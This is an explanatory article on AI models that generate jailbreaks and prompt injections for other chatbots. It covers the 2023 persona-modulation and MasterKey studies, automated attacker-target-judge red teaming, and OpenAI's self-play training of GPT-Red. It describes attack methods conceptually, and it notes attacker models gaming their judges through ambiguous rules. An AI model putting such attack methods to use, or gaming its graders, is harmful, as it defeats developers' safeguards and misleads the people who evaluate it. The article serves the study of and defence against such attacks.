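# AI models that generate jailbreaks for other chatbots, and the risk of help with bombs, drugs and money laundering

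## What is a jailbreak-generating model, and which safeguards does it test?

A jailbreak-generating model is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to write jailbreaks for other chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, the term first meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a computer or phone, and owners of Apple devices made it widely known. Users can jailbreak a chatbot with words alone, without altering it as phone owners had to alter their devices.

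Developers and researchers build jailbreak-generating models for red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. Criminals could use the same technique.

### Why a chatbot can hold knowledge and refuse to share it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that this text is far from clean because the internet is full of violence, racism and sexism, so developers have to train the model to follow rules. The collection probably also includes chemistry textbooks and court reports, so a model trained on it may know some of what a drug maker or money launderer would want to know.

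Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It mostly changes how the model responds and leaves much of its knowledge in place. One sign of this is that someone who controls a model's parameters can train the refusals away, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes. Doing so would gain an attacker little if safety training had also removed the knowledge.

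If developers kept dangerous material out of the model altogether, they would also block many honest uses. A bank's compliance officer, for example, has to know how launderers move money. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of scanning code for security holes, which a defender does to repair them and an intruder does to get in. Turning both away would be over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Developers want a model that can tell the two people apart, but it often has only their text to go on. In its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives this difficulty as the reason misuse is possible.

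Vassilev and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training did, so a model can understand some unusual requests that its safety examples don't cover. Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions, which can conflict with training them to refuse some. Wolfangel gives a simpler explanation. The maker's rules and the user's message both reach the model as text, and the model has to weigh them against each other each time.

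Because refusals can fail, companies add other safeguards around the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs for forbidden content. Anthropic presented one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), saying that models remained vulnerable despite extensive safety training. Companies also use account enforcement, which means restricting who may use a capability, reviewing past conversations for signs of abuse and closing accounts. GAO investigators who covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 encountered refusals, removed information and suspended accounts before getting past these safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

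Which of these safeguards a jailbreak-generating model tests depends on how it is used. When a developer runs one in-house against the bare model, it tests only the safety training. When the developer turns on the classifiers, they may catch a prompt that would have got past that training. Account enforcement matters once someone attacks the public service as a customer, because the company could notice thousands of failed attempts from one account. A jailbreak that works in the laboratory may therefore be of little use to someone with an ordinary account.

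### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, though news reports often treat them as the same thing. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the developer has ruled out. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its user or developer did not intend. In the most discussed kind, someone else targets the user by hiding an instruction in an email or web page, which the user's AI assistant may carry out when it reads the text. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the example of hidden text that tricks a model into uploading sensitive data to an outside server.

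Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Vassilev and colleagues call the hidden-text case indirect prompt injection. They also describe direct prompt injection, in which the user's own message overrides instructions from the company that built the application, and they class it with jailbreaks as an attack by the system's main user.

A model can improve against either prompt injection or jailbreaks without improving as much against the other. Resisting prompt injection requires recognising that a web page has no authority to give orders, while resisting a jailbreak requires recognising that a person who does have the authority to ask is asking for something harmful. OpenAI's GPT-Red, a prominent attacker model of 2026, focuses on prompt injection, so its results provide little direct evidence about whether a chatbot would explain how to make a bomb.

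### Attacker, target and judge

Automated red teaming involves three roles. Suppose a company tells its chatbot never to reveal the password "marigold" and wants to know how reliably the chatbot obeys. The company could pay people to try to get the password out of it, or it could have a second language model try.

The chatbot under attack is the target model. The second model, the attacker model, receives the goal of obtaining the password and writes a message to the target. The target replies, perhaps with a refusal. A judge, which can be a person or another model, decides whether the reply revealed the password. The attacker model then uses the reply and the verdict to write its next message. This repeats until the target reveals the password or the company's budget for attempts runs out.

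A jailbreak-generating model differs from a fixed list of trick questions because it uses feedback. Security researchers call an attacker who changes method after seeing how the defence responds an adaptive attacker. A defence that stops every question on a list may still fail against an adaptive attacker. Automation makes adapting easy. Vassilev and colleagues note that the loop requires only query access, meaning the ability to send messages to each model and read the replies, and that no human has to refine the attempts. They add that a prompt that works against one model may also work on others.

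Judging is easy in this example because the reply either contains "marigold" or doesn't. Harmful help is harder to recognise, because a reply can sound cooperative but contain nothing correct, and a lenient judge will still count it as a success. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test tasks, on which an attack obtains what the judge counts as harmful. That rate depends on the two models, the judge, and whether the researchers count attempts or tasks. For example, an attacker model that extracts eight passwords out of ten, each after many failures, scores 80% by task but far less by attempt.

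The password game uses the same loop as a jailbreak test, but its rule comes from the company's written instructions rather than from safety training. That makes the attack a direct prompt injection in NIST's terminology.

### Prompted attackers, trained attackers and unrestricted models

GPT-Red, a model built by OpenAI, produces text that misleads other language models. Press coverage tends to confuse this with breaking into computer systems or giving out dangerous information. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026), Constantin's article for the technology site The Next Web, calls the model an "AI super-hacker" that OpenAI locked away, so a reader might picture a program that breaks into banks or hands out forbidden recipes.

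The simplest jailbreak generator is an ordinary chatbot told to play the attacker. It needs no extra training, so anyone who can send messages to two models can set one up, provided the attacking model agrees to the task. This ease is in large part why the idea worried people when studies from 2023 brought it into the news.

Training an attacker takes far more work than prompting one. Over many rounds, the developer rewards a model each time it makes a target fail. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, which means training an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time, and used as much computing power as in some of its largest training runs after pre-training. The company then compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a general model that it had only prompted to attack. Both attacked a coding assistant in ten data-theft scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of the training. GPT-Red succeeded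 in more of them and used less text. The test was small, and OpenAI ran it on its own product, but the result suggests that tests with a prompted chatbot underestimate what a determined attacker could build.

An unrestricted model answers harmful requests itself, whereas an attacker model writes jailbreaks for other models. It is unrestricted either because its developer gave it little safety training or because someone later removed its refusals. Removing them requires an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, or some other way of retraining the model. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) started with a version of Google's Gemma 4 without its refusals and had another AI system try to restore safe behaviour. Deutschlandfunk reports that "liberated" models on the darknet write phishing emails and malicious code on command. An unrestricted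 model could also serve as an attacker model if someone prompted it to write jailbreaks, but most of its danger does not depend on that use.

A person who has an unrestricted model on their own computer may need no jailbreak at all. No classifier screens the conversation unless they install one, and no company can close their account. Sometimes they do not even have to remove the model's refusals. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), of the data and testing company Scale AI, tested a range of models with 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model, available only through its developer's service, did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. The figures cover only cyber misuse, so the gap could differ for drugs or explosives.

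The reason to jailbreak a closed model rather than use an unrestricted one is that the closed model is more capable. An unrestricted model will answer, but its answer may be wrong or contain only what a search engine would have found. Anthropic takes this into account in a draft scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is. The scale covers only cyberattacks, and one of its four measures is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Researchers call this uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful act compared with their chance without the AI system.

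Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show that a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today, a jailbreak that produces the same output scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The same reasoning applies to open-weight models. If a free, unrestricted model can already give a criminal an answer, extracting it from a closed model adds almost nothing, however alarming the transcript looks. The closed model is worth attacking for things the free one can't do, and that gap changes as more capable models of either kind are released. Closed chatbots are also more convenient, because people can use them in a browser, while the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware.

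### Who builds attacker models

The companies that sell chatbots have the most obvious reason to build jailbreak-generating models, since human testers are slow. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Anthropic's work, describes a bounty programme in which people spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours attacking a classifier that guards against biological misuse. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had completed an automated red-teaming system ahead of a January 2027 target, and in November it published results from Anvil, a system that uses Claude to search for weaknesses in the company's own safeguards. Anthropic says Anvil cut the time needed to find some of these weaknesses from weeks to hours.

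Developers also want attacks for adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on them. This takes more examples, and more varied ones, than people can write. OpenAI gives both reasons for building GPT-Red. It keeps the model separate from its products so that the attack skills it was trained in do not reach hostile users.

Academic researchers can compare several companies' models by one method and publish failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Government agencies also test safeguards. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute early versions of its classifiers to attack, and the agencies' red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. Staff of the British institute and of CAISI's predecessor helped write the NIST taxonomy, which covers the automated method as well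 as older manual ones.

It is unclear whether criminals use jailbreak generators. GAO lists automated attacks among the techniques available to people who want to misuse AI, and the prompted version doesn't require a laboratory. But when GAO discusses cybercriminals specifically, it says they can modify AI systems, and the darknet models in Deutschlandfunk's report are unrestricted. Neither example involves a criminal using one model to attack another. Someone who wants a phishing email can more easily buy a model that will write it. A jailbreak generator would appeal more to someone who needs an answer that only the strongest closed models can give.

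## What did the 2023 studies behind the headlines find?

Much of the early news about jailbreak-generating models goes back to two studies from 2023. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, prompted an ordinary chatbot to write jailbreaks, while Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, trained a model to write them. The first study is the source of the claim that one chatbot can get another to explain how to make methamphetamine, build a bomb or launder money, which is true, although a person had to help.

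### The persona-modulation study

Shah and colleagues wanted to show that the leading models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, would still produce harmful text despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. They relied on a known weakness: a chatbot playing a character may say things it would otherwise refuse to say. They call steering a chatbot into such a character "persona modulation". Doing it by hand took hours, and the researchers wanted to know whether a language model could do most of the work.

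The researchers used GPT-4, with no extra training, as the attacker model. A person wrote a single prompt that got GPT-4 to act as a research assistant, and GPT-4 then wrote the jailbreaks. GPT-4 was also the main target, and the researchers later sent the same jailbreaks to Claude 2 and to Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model. In preliminary experiments the older GPT-3.5 generally failed as an attacker, so the method depended on a capable model to write the prompts.

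The researchers listed 43 kinds of content that chatbot companies prohibited, from promoting racism to encouraging tax evasion. GPT-4 generated one question and 15 jailbreaks for each category. Each target answered every jailbreak three times, giving 45 answers per category and 1,935 per target. For comparison, the researchers also asked each target every question 20 times without a jailbreak. They counted every answer rather than picking the best of several. GPT-4 also judged the answers. It missed about a third of the harmful ones in a sample that the researchers labelled themselves, so they treat their rates as lower bounds.

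| Target model | Harmful answers without a jailbreak | Harmful answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The researchers swap the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna in one sentence of the paper. The figures above match the paper's table and abstract.

Shah and colleagues also report that the attack made GPT-4 give harmful answers 185 times as often. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the rate before the attack, 0.23%, amounts to only two of 860 answers (20 to each of 43 questions). If the judge had flagged four, the factor would have halved. The questions were also mild, because GPT-4's own safeguards kept it from writing very explicit ones. A chatbot could answer many of them harmlessly without refusing, so the low starting rate is weak evidence that safety training was working well before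 the attack.

The 42.48% and the result for Claude 2 are more informative. Claude 2 did worst of the three models against persona modulation, although the researchers had to deliver the jailbreaks to it in a slightly different way, so the results are not strictly comparable. It had seemed much safer than GPT-4 against an earlier attack, developed on open-weight models. Shah and colleagues cite success rates for that attack of 46.9% against GPT-4 and only 2.1% against Claude 2. All three models gave at least one harmful answer in 36 of the 43 categories, and promoting cannibalism was the only category in which none of them did.

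Using the attack to produce all 45 answers for a category took less than ten minutes and cost less than three dollars. The researchers left optional content filters off because they reasoned that an attacker would do the same, so they were mostly testing the models' safety training.

### Where the bomb, drug and laundering examples came from

None of the 43 categories covers making drugs, building weapons or laundering money. The examples that made the news came from a second version of the attack, in which a person edited GPT-4's work at each stage and then continued the conversation with the target. The researchers used this version on topics where the automatic attack had done poorly, and on some requests that OpenAI had published as examples of GPT-4 refusing successfully. They estimate that this version takes 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for an attack done entirely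 by hand. The fully automatic attack takes seconds but gets weaker results.

The 42.48% therefore excludes the methamphetamine, bomb and money-laundering answers, which the researchers selected as demonstrations. Those answers are evidence that GPT-4 could produce such text with a person guiding it, but they don't establish how often it would, or that two chatbots left alone would produce it four times in ten.

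The main press account, Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots* from late 2023, could easily have given readers that impression. It opened with the three examples and went on to the automatic success rates without mentioning that a person had edited the attacks behind the examples. The article also reported that using AI could speed up the search for jailbreaks by a factor of 25. In the paper, that factor is an upper limit for the version with human editing. Comparing the slowest manual attack with the fastest edited one gives roughly that figure, while comparing the fastest manual attack with the slowest edited one gives a factor of two.

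The mistake is easy to make from the researchers' abstract, which lists the three examples and begins the next sentence with "These automated attacks", followed by the success rate for GPT-4. Pour, rusheb and colleagues (2023) were clearer when they announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, under the same title. In that post, they attribute the methamphetamine instructions to the version with a person involved.

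The closest the automatic test came to drugs, weapons and financial crime was in the following categories, which appear in the paper's appendix.

| Category | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna-33B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting insider trading | 57.78% | 71.11% | 84.44% | 71.11% |
| Encouraging tax evasion | 77.78% | 53.33% | 71.11% | 67.41% |
| Promoting drug abuse | 73.33% | 77.78% | 20.00% | 57.04% |
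| Promoting violence | 31.11% | 68.89% | 35.56% | 45.19% |
| Supporting terrorist activities | 8.89% | 73.33% | 8.89% | 30.37% |

The attack did better on offensive opinions. Shah and colleagues describe it as particularly effective for xenophobia (96.30% on average), disinformation (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%). Support for child labour, copyright violation and cults scored slightly higher than disinformation.

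Even the rates in the table mostly concern attitudes rather than instructions. The drug category, for example, covers promoting drug abuse, not explaining how to make a drug. Under terrorism, GPT-4 wrote a question about the effect of extreme beliefs on society, and one answer that counted as harmful was a short speech praising extremism, which contained nothing a bomb maker could use. Each category also rests on a single question, so a different question could have changed any of these rates considerably. Some of the questions missed their subject. For genocide, GPT-4 wrote a question about population control, which the researchers concede is not strictly related.

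Rusheb Shah, the paper's first author, told Scientific American that for the time being the attacks mainly showed that researchers could get models to say things their developers didn't want, but that the danger might grow as models became more powerful. His team told the affected organisations about the findings before publishing and withheld the prompts. OpenAI declined to comment for the magazine's article, and Anthropic and the developers of Vicuna had not replied by the time it appeared.

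### MasterKey

Deng and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and three other universities, released their study in July 2023. They first collected 85 existing jailbreaks from a website and earlier research. These sometimes worked on OpenAI's chatbots but hardly ever on Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers then built MasterKey by fine-tuning Vicuna-13B, a smaller relative of the Vicuna model that Shah's team attacked. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case jailbreaks.

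To test whether the training had helped, the researchers compared MasterKey with three models that had not received it: the original Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each of the four models rewrote every known jailbreak in ten ways. The researchers combined the rewritten jailbreaks with 20 forbidden questions and sent them to four chatbots, for a total of 272,000 queries. The questions covered four categories that all the companies prohibited: adult content, harmful or abusive content, violations of privacy, and illegal activity. The paper's sample question for illegal activity is about robbing a bank.

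MasterKey's jailbreaks succeeded in 21.58% of queries on average, compared with 7.33% for known jailbreaks, but success rates differed greatly between chatbots. The rates below are means over the four groups of questions, calculated from the published results.

| Chatbot under attack | Known jailbreaks | Jailbreaks rewritten by GPT-4 | Jailbreaks written by MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
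| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |

Bard and Bing Chat resisted MasterKey no better than GPT-4 did. The known jailbreaks had rarely worked on them, but people had mostly written those with OpenAI's products in mind. All four chatbots gave MasterKey prohibited answers in all four groups of questions, and each did so most often on privacy questions, where MasterKey's success rate ranged from 16.60% for Bard to 49.45% for GPT-3.5.

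Perhaps the most important result is that training made Vicuna, a small model, a better attacker than GPT-4, the strongest commercial model then available. Before training, Vicuna was the worst of the four attackers, with an average success rate of about 1.4%. Some of the gain may have come from learning what the task was, since Deng and colleagues observed that the original Vicuna sometimes misunderstood it and copied out part of a prompt instead of rewriting it. Only about 26% of the jailbreaks MasterKey wrote worked even once.

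The researchers also ran a small test on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, using translations of 20 of the jailbreaks. The success rate was 6.45%. They kept the test small partly because repeated failed attempts led to the account's suspension, an early example of account enforcement hindering automated attacks.

The coverage of MasterKey contained errors too, mostly about numbers. NTU Singapore (2023) claimed in a December press release that MasterKey's prompts were three times as effective as prompts written by language models, and Malay Mail (2024) repeated a version of the claim. MasterKey's prompts were three times as effective as the known jailbreaks, but about 1.9 times as effective as jailbreaks that GPT-4 had rewritten. VICE's *This AI Chatbot is Trained to Jailbreak Other Chatbots* gave 46.69% as the average success rate against GPT-3.5, but in the paper that is the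 rate for adult content alone. The article also said the tool had created malware, but MasterKey writes jailbreaks.

NTU Singapore also claimed that such a model could keep producing new jailbreaks after developers had patched their chatbots. In the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers train AI chatbots to 'jailbreak' rival chatbots*, Shaikh called MasterKey's advertised ability to keep learning "unsettling". MasterKey may well have had that ability, but Deng and colleagues report no test against patched chatbots in their evaluation.

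Deng's team reported its findings to the companies, which then patched the chatbots, according to the researchers. VICE noted that some of the companies, including OpenAI, did not explain what they had changed. Yuekang Li, one of the researchers, told the magazine that ChatGPT used to explain why it could not answer a malicious question, but now just refused, like its competitors. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists MasterKey as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any direct harm (OECD: *NTU researchers develop 'Masterkey' AI to jailbreak ChatGPT and other chatbots*, 2024).

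### Answers that nobody checked

Together, the two teams showed that a commercially available chatbot could write working jailbreaks for itself and its competitors for a few dollars, and that a small open-weight model could learn to do the same. The jailbreaks worked on products that millions of people were using. Neither team tested the quality of the answers that the jailbreaks produced.

Deng and colleagues say they counted a success when a chatbot tried to answer a forbidden question, and did not check whether the answer was correct. Shah and colleagues had their judge decide only whether a text contained harmful content of the relevant kind. They acknowledge that a proper measure of harm would also consider whether the information is hard to find with an ordinary search engine, which theirs did not.

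The two studies' rates cannot be compared with each other because MasterKey's test was harder. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.48% of the time in Shah's study of persona modulation and about 14.5% of the time in Deng's study of MasterKey. Shah's team asked mild questions and had GPT-4 write jailbreaks to suit each one, while Deng's team asked openly for forbidden help and used the same jailbreaks for all 20 questions.

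These rates are all out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models tested several times over, and a chatbot in 2026 may also have safeguard classifiers that neither team had to get past. Because GPT-3.5 failed as an attacker and GPT-4 succeeded, Shah and colleagues suspected that more advanced models would be more dangerous attackers. Developers have since trained far stronger attackers, including OpenAI's GPT-Red.

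## How do developers train one model to attack another, and does it make chatbots safer?

Developers train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. If they then train a chatbot on the attacks that worked, the chatbot should learn to resist them. OpenAI's results with GPT-Red are good evidence that this works for prompt injection, but GPT-5.6 resisted jailbreaks only about as well as the models before it.

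### Attackers before GPT-Red

Researchers were using one model to attack another before the idea made headlines in 2023. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, to write questions for a chatbot that also ran on Gopher. A smaller model classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. The chatbot was guided only by a written prompt, so these were not jailbreaks in the sense of getting past safety training.

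Using only a prompt, the researchers had an attacker model write 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. That gave the researchers more than 18,000 failures, enough to sort into groups and see which kinds of question caused trouble. After reinforcement learning, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one kind of question, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

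Repetition like this makes an attacker much less useful, because a chatbot trained on thousands of versions of one question learns to handle only that question. Perez and colleagues reduced the repetition by penalising the attacker for writing too differently from how it wrote before this training. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers, although it succeeded less often.

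In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to produce attacks that were both varied and successful by splitting the job in two. An ordinary language model first listed many goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success. Two of their examples are instructions for hijacking a car and guidance on laundering money, which differ enough that a chatbot may refuse one and not the other. The researchers then trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal, rewarding it when an attack succeeded and when its style or tactics differed from those of its earlier attempts. They report that its attacks were effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods.

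Both studies trained the attacker against a target model that didn't change. Perez and colleagues had suggested training the two models together, so that the target would keep learning to resist the attacker's new attacks. Other researchers tried this on a smaller scale before OpenAI did it with GPT-Red.

### Who earns what in self-play

In self-play, the target also learns, and researchers call it the defender. Suppose an AI assistant is summarising a user's unread email, and the attacker can rewrite one of the emails. The attacker tries to make the assistant forward a private file to a stranger.

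The attacker drafts an email, tries it on the assistant and revises it based on what the assistant does. When it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits one final version. OpenAI discards the practice runs, checks that the final email follows the rules and puts it in the inbox. The assistant then carries out its task, and OpenAI scores and adjusts both models before the next round.

| What the assistant does | Does the attacker earn a reward? | Does the assistant earn a reward? |
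|---|---|---|
| Forwards the file | Yes | No |
| Ignores the planted instruction and writes the summary | No | Yes |
| Ignores the planted instruction but never writes the summary | No | No |

The rewards vary by task, but this is the usual pattern for hidden instructions. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing, even if the assistant sends the file. The last row of the table matters because an assistant could protect itself from malicious email by reading no email at all, which would make it useless.

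Other tasks resemble the password game described earlier, in which a company tells its chatbot to keep a word secret. In these tasks, a simple program can check whether the chatbot revealed the secret, and OpenAI often sets the rewards so that one model wins exactly when the other loses.

That symmetrical version is close to the idealised game behind self-play, which can be written in one line:

$$\min_{D}\;\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,h\big(g,\,D(A(g))\big)\,\big]$$

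Here *g* is a goal drawn from a list, *A(g)* is the attack that the attacker writes for it, and *D(A(g))* is the defender's response. The function *h* scores how harmful that response is, from 0 to 1, and the symbol before the brackets means the average over all goals. Developers train the attacker *A* to make this average as large as possible, and the defender *D* to make it as small as possible even as the attacker adapts.

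An invented example shows why it matters that the attacker adapts. One chatbot fails against 24% of attacks of one kind and none of another, while a second fails against 15% of both kinds. On a fixed test with equal numbers of each kind, the first chatbot looks better, with a failure rate of 12% compared with 15%. Self-play favours the second chatbot, because an attacker that can choose will use only the kind of attack that works on the first, which then fails 24% of the time.

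Real training differs from this idealised game. A defender could win the game by refusing everything, so OpenAI also rewards it for finishing its task. The attacker is also limited in what it may change, because real attackers can't change everything. In the email example, it could rewrite the message but not the assistant's own instructions.

No one can measure *h* directly either. For jailbreaks, OpenAI has a judge score how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

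The formula also assumes that the attacker finds the best possible attack, but a trained attacker may miss it. A defender that beats GPT-Red may therefore still lose to a person who uses an attack that GPT-Red never found.

### Repetition, cheating and over-specialised attackers

Attacker models still tend to repeat themselves, as they did in 2022. Self-play helps because the defender learns to resist a repeated attack, which then stops working. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender caught up, then rose again when the attacker switched to a new attack. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and more complicated ones only later.

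An attacker learns whatever earns the reward, which can include tricks that cause no genuine failure. It might alter part of the defender's environment that no outsider could reach. Some of OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules, so that the automatic judge recorded a violation where a person might have seen none. In jailbreak training, an attacker could put the forbidden content in its own message and get the defender to repeat it in another form, which would score as harmful but give the user no new information.

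OpenAI uses ordinary code and other language models to reject such attacks. It also rejects jailbreaks that don't look like plausible conversations. The company calls its checks on prompt injections highly effective, but bases this on reading examples and gives no figure for how many cheats got through. It later improved the grading of some tests to remove ambiguity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model.

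An attacker can still overfit to one defender. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker became very good against that defender but worse against others. Even in self-play, where the defender is trained too, an attacker facing a single defender often ended up using a narrow class of attacks.

To address this, OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them and the attacker had to find each one's weakness. To test this, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not work there, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each opponent.

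### How OpenAI built GPT-Red

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The company then trained it against a range of earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI adapted some of the training tasks from ones it already used to teach its models to browse the web, handle email and calendars, or write code. It gave the attacker, GPT-Red, control of one small part of each task. For example, GPT-Red might edit a single web page or a few files. In some tasks, it had to place its instructions in an image. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary training so that GPT-Red would remain good at following instructions, which it needed to keep to the rules.

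GPT-Red can practise on a defender before it submits an attack, and this makes a large difference. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI found that another attacker model succeeded more often when it could learn from each try than when it made the same number of tries independently. The gap widened as the number of tries grew.

OpenAI first trained GPT-Red to attack by having it play against defenders other than GPT-5.6. It then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections and trained GPT-5.6 to resist them. OpenAI had already used less capable predecessors of GPT-Red to help train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper and GPT-5.3 according to its announcement.

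### Does the training work?

The cleanest evidence comes from a small experiment in which OpenAI changed only the attacker. It trained versions of a smaller GPT-5 model to keep to a company's instructions when a user tried to override them. One version trained against an attacker that OpenAI had prompted but not trained. Another trained against a similar attacker that could test its attacks on the defender first. A third trained through self-play. On tests not used in training, the self-play version improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

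The results for GPT-5.6 come from a far more capable model but are harder to interpret, because OpenAI changed many things between models. Several of these results use scenarios from a public contest in late 2025, in which people tried to slip hidden instructions to AI assistants. OpenAI recreated the contest in-house and first had GPT-Red attack an older model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

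Part of that gap comes from being able to practice on the defender. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had prompted but not trained to attack, did about as well as the people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better once it could test its attempts on the defender. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't.

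The company then repeated the exercise with newer targets and ran several other tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in the contest scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks written by people for the contest | The model resisted all of them, once a person had corrected one grading error |
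| A family of direct prompt injections on which GPT-5.1 scored 5.2% | The model resisted 95.9% |

The 84% and under-4% figures aren't directly comparable. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one attack that worked, while the under-4% figure is the average success rate across attempts. GPT-Red gets many attempts in each scenario, and most of them may be poor ones. The improvement is still real, because success rates under the same method fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

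OpenAI expects a real attacker to do worse than GPT-Red did in this exercise, because GPT-Red could practise on the target and use all its tools, and OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards that surround the model in its products.

The range of 50% to 89% comes from a deliberately hard set of tests. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept some of the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each type of task and left coding assistants out of the training entirely. GPT-5.6's training therefore carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but the model still failed a large share of the hardest cases, although a few of those failures may be grading errors.

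GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its results against GPT-Red are the least informative about how it would handle other attackers. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model. The human-written attacks are a more independent check, but they came from a contest held before GPT-5.6 existed, so the contestants could not adapt to it.

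### What the results leave out

These figures are for prompt injection, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.6 would explain how to make a bomb or a drug. A model could score 100% on every test in the table and still answer a dangerous question from its own user.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attempt jailbreaks by steering conversations towards help with self-harm, crime, or biological, chemical and cyber threats. Some attacks took a single message and others built up over several. But OpenAI gives no success rate for these jailbreaks, and the attacks it describes adding to GPT-5.6's training are prompt injections. It concludes that GPT-5.6 is highly robust to prompt injections "and other types of attacks", but reports no jailbreak results to support this. It acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on long conversations, and plans to change that.

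OpenAI tests its models against jailbreaks separately, using strategies that its red-teamers developed for multi-turn conversations. A judge scores whether the replies would meaningfully help someone cause harm. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as recent models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI released an updated version in August, and its safety report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), again describes the results as comparable to those of earlier models.

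Resistance to prompt injection rose considerably over the same generations. On one of OpenAI's tests, which covers web search and connections to other software, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. One would expect this contrast if adversarial training mainly improves resistance to the kind of attack it uses.

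It isn't proof, because the tests differ in difficulty. OpenAI regards its jailbreak results as indicative rather than definitive and is still changing the test. The test also leaves out the classifiers that help block harmful answers in the actual product. It combines all subjects in one score, so the score can't show whether the model got better at refusing questions about explosives but worse at refusing questions about something else.

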